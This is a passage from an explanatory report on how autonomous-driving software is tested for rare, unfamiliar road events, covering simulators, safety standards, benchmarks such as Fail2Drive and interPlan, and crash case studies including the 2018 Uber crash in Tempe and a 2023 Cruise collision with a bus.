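Developers can't wait for every rare event to happen on the road, so they also create some themselves. The cheapest way is to alter recordings. Engineers might take a recording of a cyclist passing a junction and change the cyclist's speed, starting point and direction, the timing of the traffic light and the position of a parked van. With 10 values for each of these five features, one recording yields 100,000 tests, but all of them are still variations on something a car has recorded. For a closed-loop test, engineers also have to replace the recorded road users with simulated ones.

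Track tests use the car's real sensors, brakes and tyres. Staff can put a dummy behind a van, flood a lane or tip a trailer on its side. Each run takes time and money, so developers can stage far fewer scenes on a track than in a simulator, and someone has to think of each one. A track is most useful for checking a simulator. If the simulated car stops in 12 metres on wet asphalt and the real one needs 16, engineers know that thousands of simulated results are too favourable.

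A developer also needs to decide what counts as passing, because some collisions are unavoidable. Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). The model represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo can use it only for simulated events, not crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

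For example, suppose a pedestrian appears from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² once its driver responds. A reference driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, Green's figure for responding to a surprise, has five metres left to brake and hits the pedestrian at 6.3 m/s. An automated system that responds in half a second stops 6.7 metres short of the pedestrian.

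The result depends heavily on the starting speed. A careful person might have approached the van at 7 m/s and would then have stopped in time, even with the slower response. If the reference driver starts at the same speed as the automated car, the test measures only reactions after the danger appears. It doesn't measure the anticipation that would have avoided the danger, and anticipation matters more than reaction in a study of priors.

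Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results suggest that it would prevent many of the crashes people have now. But the sample contains only situations in which a human driver failed, so it is unlikely to include one that confuses software but that any person would handle easily, such as a worker waving cars past a red light.

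### Can a simulator produce realistic novelty?

Generative models can create scenes that no car has recorded. Waymo introduced one, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos. It produces camera images and matching lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, change the road layout or make the ego vehicle drive differently. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant in the road.

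A simulator trained only on ordinary driving would simulate rare events poorly. Left to run freely, it would produce them about as often as they appear in its training data, or less often, for the same reasons that forecasting models do. Engineers can request a rare event directly, but the model then has to fill in details that were rare or absent in its training data. Training on general video helps because people have filmed many floods, fires and escaped animals, even where robotaxis have not.

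How much it helps depends on what is new in the scene. A new appearance, such as snow on a familiar street, is probably easiest, because the model only has to change how the scene looks, not how anyone moves. New objects are harder. Ordinary video shows what a flooded underpass looks like but contains no lidar readings, so the model has to infer how laser pulses reflect from moving water. New behaviour is harder still, because the test may depend on whether a frightened driver reverses, swerves or gets out of the car. A realistic picture is not evidence that the model has predicted these responses correctly, and there may be no data to check them against if nobody has recorded such an event.

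The simulator and the planner can also share a wrong expectation, in which case the test seems to confirm the expectation instead of revealing the error. The same can happen when a plan is checked against a forecast.

Failures in simulation are more informative than passes. Engineers can look at a scene where the car failed and judge whether it could happen, but after a pass they don't know whether the planner is sound or the simulator left out the difficulty. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a planner has a certain fault, and a 30% chance that the simulator is realistic enough to expose it. A pass lowers the chance of the fault only to 0.35 / 0.85, or 41%. Running the same simulator a million more times adds almost no information if every run leaves out the same detail.

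### Standards for hazards nobody has listed

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two voluntary standards that deal with this problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or abilities fall short. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They also run varied tests to find unknown hazards, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard provides no way to count the hazards that remain unknown, so this argument has to rest partly on how thoroughly the developers searched.

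UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Koopman, the engineer who described the construction worker holding a stop sign, led the drafting of the standard. It includes long lists of hazards so that developers have to address those they might otherwise overlook or explain why they don't apply. It also calls for measurements on the road that would reveal false assumptions. For example, if a safety case assumes that the car recognises temporary signs 99.9% of the time, the company should keep measuring whether it does.

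Regulators have begun to take the same approach. On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the rules centre on a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a driverless system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and that the manufacturer must monitor its performance after deployment.

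Manufacturers must combine virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). To address the weakness of simulation, the rules also require virtual tools to meet credibility criteria. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from June 2026 describes a proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach has an advantage for rare situations, because a manufacturer could train a planner to pass a fixed list of tests without preparing it for situations outside the list. But it depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, and the guidance for assessors was still a draft after the vote, with a revised version due in September.

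The forum adopted the rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the US, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement. It quotes a UNECE official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM gave a date about a month after the vote.

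The US vote does not by itself require American manufacturers to submit a safety case. A country that votes for a rule under the 1998 agreement agrees to consider it in its own rulemaking, and the US has long let manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of approving each model before sale. Federal monitoring relies largely on the crash reports that IIHS worked hard to clean. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for these reports in June 2025, which should remove many trivial incidents, but companies still don't have to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring monthly mileage reports, broken down by location and by whether a person was supervising the car.

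## What do driving models do in benchmarks built to be unfamiliar?

Most simulator tests reuse the kinds of scene that the models trained on. In CARLA, the simulator in which PlanT 2.0 learned to drive, a standard construction site always has the same warning sign and row of cones. A model can pass a test on such sites by working out that something is in its lane and steering round it, or by changing lanes whenever it detects the familiar sign or cones. Both strategies earn the same score, so a high score may reflect memorization. Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, changes the scene to distinguish the two strategies.

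### The same road with one change

Fail2Drive contains 200 routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road, starting point and traffic. The first contains a standard CARLA scene or ordinary road, and the second is the same except for one change. For example, a pedestrian crosses on the first route and a deer crosses at the same place on the second. If a model stops for the pedestrian but hits the deer, neither the road nor the traffic can explain the difference. CARNOVEL, an older CARLA benchmark, also puts planners in unfamiliar scenes, but without matching each to a familiar route.

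The changes belong to 17 classes of scenario, which make four kinds of demand on the car:

- Ignoring something irrelevant, such as a construction site in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.
- Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a car parked at an odd angle.
- Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar reason, such as an animal in the road or a car ahead that brakes without brake lights.
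- Doing something new, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

The routes average 219 metres, so each contains one event and a failure has one likely cause. Developers can't train their models on the new scenes, but they can use models pretrained on other data, including images and text from the internet.

Fail2Drive takes two measures from the Bench2Drive benchmark. The driving score starts with the percentage of the route that the car completes and multiplies it by a penalty factor for each infraction. If a car completes 80% of a route and has one collision with a penalty factor of 0.6, it scores 48. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean:

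HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers. It is zero if the success rate is zero, even when the car covered much of each route before failing.

### How far the scores fell

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models and one rule-based program over the routes three times, with different random seeds:

| Model | Input | Success rate, familiar → altered (%) | Harmonic mean, familiar → altered | Change in harmonic mean |
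|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 → 31.4 | 30.3 → 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 → 27.6 | 41.2 → 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0 → 46.0 | 52.5 → 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 → 56.7 | 72.4 → 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera, vision-language model | 79.3 → 55.0 | 80.9 → 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 → 61.1 | 80.8 → 67.5 | −16.5% |
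| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 64.8 | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | True object positions | 97.0 → 95.3 | 96.3 → 94.6 | −1.7% |

The learned models' success rate fell by 22.8% on average in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on the familiar routes but lost the most on the altered ones, where TransFuser++ overtook it. The gap between the best and worst of the four strongest models shrank from 14 points to 6.

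A small fall is not always a good sign. TCP lost only 9.1%, but it had already failed most of the familiar routes. In the scenes that require steering round an obstacle, UniAD's harmonic mean even rose by 84%, from about 7 to 13. For this reason Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their detailed analysis to the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes. Their harmonic means changed as follows:

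| What the altered route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering round an obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

### A blocked road and a painted wall

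On the fully blocked road, lorries, vans or hay bales cover every lane for 60 seconds. The car only has to stop, wait and drive on once the road is clear. Although PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, its harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, the largest drop of any model. The harmonic mean of TransFuser++ fell by 26.7%. In one run, its perception output correctly marked a vehicle across the road, but its planning output set full speed and the car crashed into the vehicle.

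Better sensors would not have prevented that crash. In CARLA's standard scenes, a car can always get past an obstacle, so the expert never waits for one to go away. The models had learned to stop for other reasons, such as red lights, but they did not stop for a blocked road.

Another class of scenario puts a large wall across the road. On four of its five routes, a photograph of a road covers the wall. All four models fell from a harmonic mean of about 100 to zero, meaning none completed any wall route without an infraction. On one route, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture.

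The photograph cannot explain all of these failures. The fifth wall is plain brick, and SimLingo tried to change lanes to get round it even though it filled the whole road. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, so the photograph could not have misled it. TransFuser++ has lidar, which can measure the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it.

### People in the lane and missing cones

In a third class, a small group of pedestrians walks in the car's lane, in the same direction as the car. The car should follow slowly or overtake when it is safe. The models often came too close and hit the group when it paused. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87% of cases. SimLingo can also describe its driving in words, and it often mentioned following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language in its training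 data. SimLingo did slow down, so it had learned part of the right response.

Earlier edits to PlanT 2.0's object list suggested a shortcut, and the construction sites test it while the car is driving. When the cones were removed and only the large warning sign was left in the lane, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to zero. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead. Its score fell from 33.2 to zero without the sign, though it was already doing badly on these sites. SimLingo's score fell less in the same test, from 75.7 to 56.1.

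The four models did just as badly with other obstacles. They scored between 11 and 23 on the routes with unfamiliar objects in the lane, although the objects were large and clearly visible in the camera images and lidar data. Many of the objects came from the same library as CARLA's own, so strange graphics probably don't explain the low scores. When a car was parked at an unusual angle, the perception outputs of HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often showed it at the standard angle. In these cases, the prior overrode the sensor data before planning began. TransFuser++ sometimes got past the car anyway because its path happened to leave enough room.

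Slowing and stopping generalised much better to new causes. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to pigs and crocodiles. Three of the four models handled altered stop signs as well as normal ones. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of cases, up from 6% with normal signs. It still recognised the altered signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

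In CARLA's standard scenes, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way at a junction. When a test required slowing for an ordinary car that did the same, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions. The other vehicle's movement gave the same warning in both versions, so these two models apparently relied on a prior about how each type of vehicle behaves.

### How much of the fall comes from novelty?

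The paired routes have the same road and traffic, but not always the same difficulty. When a deer replaces a pedestrian, the car has to stop on both routes, so the 7.2% fall comes mostly from unfamiliarity. But the familiar route paired with the lorry blockage has no obstacle, so the 53.6% fall combines the effects of unfamiliarity and greater difficulty. Training a copy of the same model on blocked roads would help separate these effects. If its score there rose to nearly 100, the original failure would be mainly due to novelty.

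Gerstenecker and colleagues created the rule-based program, PDMLite-F2D, by extending PDM-Lite to handle these very scenarios, so its loss of only 1.7% doesn't show that rules cope better with the unexpected. Its score does show that a car with perfect information can complete almost all the routes, so the learned models were not given impossible tasks. But it doesn't show how the rules would have performed before anyone knew what the test contained, or that a single camera provides enough information to detect a wall with a road printed on it.

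The choice of scenes affects the average too. Fail2Drive contains several construction tests, which can expose PlanT 2.0's known reliance on cones. A random sample of unfamiliar scenes might have produced a smaller drop. Each class has only about six altered routes, so although the zero on all the wall routes is clear enough, a difference of a few points between two models in one class could be chance.

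Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads, but they consider robustness in CARLA necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness in the real world. Calling it necessary is fair for models that learn to drive in CARLA, but a model trained on real camera images might fail there just because the simulated images differ from real ones. The benchmark gives strong evidence that a model can detect an obstacle and still lack a suitable response, but it does not measure how often that happens in a robotaxi.

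### Adding obstacles to real traffic

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a benchmark based on real traffic instead of a simulated town. It takes scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with its own simulator, and adds obstacles, traffic and new destinations. It has 80 scenarios, 10 for each of eight types, including a crash site, a construction zone and a pedestrian crossing near a bus stop. The planners tested are all privileged, like PlanT 2.0.

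The researchers first tried simply searching existing nuPlan scenes for those in which PDM-Closed, the leading rule-based planner, scored below 60%. They found 51, but 20 were simulation failures, such as a car that started off the road. In eight more, simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Another 13 involved basic mistakes in ordinary driving. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a scene is hard for the right reasons.

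PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan. Five learned planners scored between 50 and 75 on the ordinary scenes and between 4 and 25 on interPlan. Their ranking also changed, with GameFormer leading PDM-Open 75 to 54 on the ordinary scenes but trailing it 11 to 25 on interPlan.

The results match Fail2Drive's on which skills transfer. When a pedestrian stepped out, the three best learned planners on this task scored between 44 and 56. None of the five learned planners scored above 8 when overtaking a parked vehicle required using the oncoming lane. At crash sites, the learned planner DTPP was the only planner of any kind to score above zero. Driving past a crash site requires the unusual judgement that two vehicles in the road are permanently stopped, when most stopped vehicles soon move off.

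The two benchmarks penalise opposite mistakes. On Fail2Drive's blocked road, driving on causes a crash and waiting earns full marks. At interPlan's crash sites, a car that waits behind the wreck scores zero because there is a way round. A planner that stopped for everything unfamiliar would do well on the first test and fail the second. To do well on both, a planner has to judge whether there is enough free space to pass.

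More than half of PDM-Closed's score of 42 came from the three groups of lane-change scenarios, even though the planner cannot change lanes. It scored 62 in each group by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. An even simpler program that only follows its lane at a safe distance scored 31, ahead of all five learned planners. The interPlan results therefore show that the learned planners were unreliable, but they are only weak evidence that the rule-based planners could handle the new situations.

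By 2026, better rules had raised the top score considerably. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD. It searches for a new route through the lanes at every step instead of only at the start, and considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic. It also adds typical manoeuvres from the nuPlan recordings to its candidate paths. When it detects that the road is blocked, it reduces the penalty for leaving the normal driving area or using the wrong side of the road.

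RAD scored 72 on interPlan. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the benchmark's difficulty is geometric, meaning that the car needs a way to change lanes or get round an obstacle rather than a better understanding of the scene. This suggests that some long-tail failures can be fixed without common sense. But interPlan had been public since 2024, so RAD's designers could have built it with these situations in mind. RAD also beat PDM-Closed on ordinary nuPlan scenes, though, which makes it less likely that they fitted it only to interPlan.

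### Rare scenes from Waymo's cars

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes its scenes from real events in Waymo's driving records, whereas benchmarks built by adding obstacles contain only what their designers thought of. In a trial on 6.4 million miles, written rules and a multimodal language model picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed those miles and kept about 30% of them, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The finished dataset has 4,021 segments, with scenes such as a flock of birds, a falling scooter and a flooded road.

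The search can miss strange objects because many of its rules use the objects, tracks and predictions that Waymo's own software recorded. If that software labelled a strange object as an ordinary car, a rule for finding strange objects would miss it. Searching the images with a language model should recover some of these cases, but nobody can count the ones that both methods missed.

Because the scenes are recordings, the test is open-loop. Such tests usually measure the distance between the model's path and the path the car actually took, which can be misleading in an emergency. If the recorded car swerved left and swerving right was just as safe, a model that chooses right gets a large error. Xu and colleagues therefore had trained people rate three possible five-second paths in each scene from 0 to 10. Raters deducted two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and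 one for needless braking or inefficiency, with further deductions for combined faults.

The rater feedback score compares a model's path with each rated path at three and five seconds. A path within the tolerance gets the rater's full score, s. Outside it, the score falls to:

s × 0.1^(m − 1)

Here m is the larger of the sideways error and the error along the road, after each is divided by its tolerance. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. At lower speeds they shrink to as little as half these values. The method takes the best match among the three rated paths at each of the two times, averages the two results and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

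Suppose the best path has a rating of 10, and a model's path is 1.5 metres to one side of it at three seconds but within the tolerance at five. The model gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, at three seconds and 10 at five seconds, so its final score is the average, 6.6. A model whose path turns right when every rated path turns left still gets 4.

This minimum makes dangerous plans hard to detect in an average. If a model scores 8 in every scene, then starts choosing a disastrous path in one scene out of 20, its average falls only to 7.8. The top two models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored 7.986 and 7.779, so a difference of about 0.2 could decide the ranking. The average does not show whether the higher-scoring model chooses fewer disastrous paths or just plans slightly smoother ones in ordinary scenes.

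The 19 entries to Waymo's public competition ranked differently depending on the measure used. A model called WayNet was among the best by average distance from the recorded path, but its rater score was much lower than most. HMVLM had one of the highest rater scores despite a worse distance error than many entries. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between the two measures, so ranking models by distance is a poor guide to which one people would trust in these scenes.

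### Does language-model pretraining help?

The benchmark results give limited support to the idea that a language model's general knowledge helps on an unfamiliar road. In Waymo's competition, Poutine, the top model described by Xu and colleagues, used a pretrained vision-language model, as did HMVLM, which scored 7.736, and AutoVLA, which scored 7.556. Two diffusion planners without a language model scored 7.717 and 7.779, and a small network, also without one, scored 7.543, almost the same as AutoVLA.

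Training differences can explain some of this spread. Poutine used reinforcement learning with the rater feedback score, which decided the competition, as its reward, while AutoVLA's reward was based on distance from the recorded path. Xu and colleagues suggest that language-model planners also benefit more from extra datasets because reasoning in words helps them combine different sources. But HMVLM trained only on Waymo's dataset and scored higher than AutoVLA, which used two more datasets. The entries differ in too many ways for the ranking to isolate the effect of pretraining.

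Results on Fail2Drive are similarly mixed. SimLingo, which has a pretrained vision-language model, lost more on the altered routes than HiP-AD or TransFuser++. Its harmonic mean was the highest of the sensor-based models in the steering category, at 45.9, but the lowest of the four strong models when it needed a new behaviour, at 31.2. Its pretraining had probably included many pictures of people walking in roads, but the driving part still had to learn how to follow them, and its CARLA training included no examples of this.

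A more controlled comparison comes from LAD, the language-model planner in Ghosh and colleagues' study. It scored 40 on interPlan, the best result among the learned planners they compared, against 32 for PlanTF, the planner whose design they built on. They also added LAD's parts one at a time and tested each version on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| PlanTF | 61.61 |
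| With 128 moving objects instead of 32 | 59.73 |
| With static objects, such as cones and barriers | 68.49 |
| With a new planning output | 68.90 |
| With a language model and general driving questions | 69.75 |
| With questions about the car's own plan | 70.77 |

Language accounts for 1.87 points of the improvement, while giving the planner information about cones and barriers added 8.76. The comparison introduces the language model and the driving questions together, so even the first language gain may come partly from the new training data. Combining LAD with RAD scored 74 on interPlan, only two points more than RAD's rules alone.

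In 2024, Hallgarten and colleagues had achieved the best result on interPlan with a similar combination, in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and rules computed the path. This suggests that language models can contribute to planning, but by 2026 improved rules had provided most of the benefit without a language model. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. LAD produces a plan in 43 milliseconds, or 102 milliseconds if it first generates up to 10 tokens of reasoning, though on a workstation graphics card rather than a computer in a car.

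Written reasoning is useful only if the plan depends on it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tests this with KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenes, 400 of them for testing. A model receives video from several cameras and the car's past movement, describes the situation and its intended steering and acceleration, and then plans a path. The study's main finding is that the paths do not yet reliably follow the reasoning, so a model could write that it should stop for a blocked road and still plan to drive on.

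KITScenes LongTail defines rarity more broadly than Fail2Drive. It includes accidents, road closures and bad weather, but also night driving, lane changes and overtaking, because most recorded driving consists of daytime trips along a lane or through a normal turn. A model's poor result there could therefore reveal a weakness in a fairly common manoeuvre, not necessarily in a situation missing from its training data.

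Better labels may make language models more useful. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) adds labels to WOD-E2E that mark which objects should affect the car's decision and explain why. The labels are meant to help a model base its plan on those objects, and the paper reports better planning in long-tail scenes. This training addresses the gap between description and action more directly than general pretraining does, but a model can still learn to give a familiar explanation without acting on it.

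### When a forecaster changes datasets

A forecasting model can do worse on another company's recordings, even in ordinary traffic, because the sensors, maps and cities are different. Yao (2026) measured this in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, using two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open. Yao first put both datasets in the same format, with five seconds of history, 4.1 seconds to predict, and only the map features found in both.

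The study compares two established models, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, with two of Yao's own, EP-F and EP-Q. The established models represent a path as a series of points. Yao's models use polynomials, smooth curves that a few numbers can describe, for both the paths and the map. This table gives the average error in metres of each model's single most probable path:

| Model | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse |
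|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.99 | 1.74 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| EP-F | 1.08 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| EP-Q | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.46 |

Among models trained on Argoverse and scored on a single predicted path, EP-Q ranked last on Argoverse but first on Waymo, while QCNet fell from first to second. When each model could predict six paths, QCNet stayed slightly ahead of EP-Q on Waymo, with an error of 0.52 metres against 0.53, so the reversal depends partly on the number of paths allowed.

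EP-Q's error hardly changed between the two test sets, but the Waymo scenes were easier in this comparison, which could hide the effect of changing datasets. A fairer check uses the same test scenes and changes only the training data. On the Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse instead of Waymo raised the error by 39% for EP-Q, 60% for QCNet and 96% for Forecast-MAE. On the Argoverse scenes, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse raised the error by 26% for EP-Q, 84% for QCNet and 63% for Forecast-MAE. EP-Q was the most robust in both directions, but all the models did better with training data from the same source as the test.

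Models trained on Waymo did not transfer better than those trained on Argoverse, even though Waymo had 472,235 training examples and Argoverse had 199,908. Yao lists several possible reasons, including noisier measurements in Argoverse, the easier Waymo task and training settings originally chosen for Argoverse, but the experiment does not separate them. It does show that a forecaster's rank on the dataset it was trained on is weak evidence about its rank on another, even without floods, crashes or animals in the road.

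Unfamiliar scenes can also be easier than familiar ones. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on simulated streets and roundabouts in Parma, Italy, then tested it on motorways and on streets it had not seen. The planner collided in 3.75% of familiar episodes and 2.75% of unfamiliar ones. It stayed on the road throughout 93.75% of familiar episodes and 98% of unfamiliar ones.

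The motorways were faster than anything in the training data, but they required fewer difficult decisions and no sharp turns. The planner could reuse what it had learned about following a lane and keeping its distance. With only 100 starting situations in the unfamiliar set, the difference in collisions is too small to show that the planner drove more safely there. Ceresini and colleagues also noticed that it had more trouble staying in the centre of the lane at motorway speeds, which did not show up in the collision rate or the road-keeping score.

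## What happened when other road users did not behave as predicted?

Crash records rarely show what a driving system predicted just before a collision, but four cases are documented well enough to reconstruct. The NTSB examined the logs of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Cruise, Waymo and Zoox each described a wrong prediction in a recall report to NHTSA. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

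### Tempe, March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along Mill Avenue at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's classification and forecast at each stage:

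| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Keeps to its route |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Keeps to its route |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Keeps to its route |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Keeps to its route |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Keeps to its route |
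| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Keeps to its route |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Keeps to its route |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A tracker that estimates velocity from successive positions needs at least two of them:

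velocity = (current position − previous position) / time between them

When the software had only one position for her, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class then lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software combined that history with the typical goal of the class, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to follow the lane. So the software switched between predicting a stationary object and predicting one moving along the road, and never predicted a person walking across it.

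Even at 1.5 seconds, when she was partly in the car's lane, the software predicted that she would stay still. It planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds it correctly detected a danger of collision, but it predicted the path of a bicycle travelling along the lane.

A forecast based only on the pedestrian's movement would have been more accurate. She entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away. At an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s, she would cover about 5.5 metres in that time, enough to cross a typical lane and reach the car's lane. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on automatic braking.

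The NTSB gives two explanations for why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In its account of the data, it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing there, and that classification is difficult for any such system. The second explanation fits better with the rule described earlier, that the software could predict such a crossing for someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian. The bicycle may also have made her harder to classify.

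The goals in Uber's software did not reflect the company's experience with people crossing away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and it trained the operators to watch for them.

### The braking delay and the operator

The wrong forecasts were only part of the cause. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it expected false alarms. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, instead of braking as hard as the limits allowed to reduce the impact.

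By the time the software detected the emergency, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits. Its deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had 1.2 seconds left. Braking immediately within the limits would have cut the impact speed to roughly 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have been about 23 mph. Removing the delay would have made the crash less severe, but an earlier forecast would have helped far more.

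The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off when Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The Volvo braking system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

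The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

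The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Drivers similarly go longer without looking at the road when it is predictable. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash.

Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put two people in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. Because the engineers knew what had happened, the simulation is good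 evidence that they fixed the fault behind the Tempe crash, but weaker evidence that the software could handle other unexpected movements.

### A bus in two sections

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes what happened:

1. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, which detected both sections.
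2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
3. The bus slowed down, but the software wrongly calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would move with it.
4. The car began to brake, but too late.

The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's account in The Robot Report.

It usually makes sense to keep predicting the movement of something that has gone out of sight. If a cyclist passes behind a van, for example, a car should expect the cyclist to come out on the other side. Many trackers combine a prediction with each new measurement:

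estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

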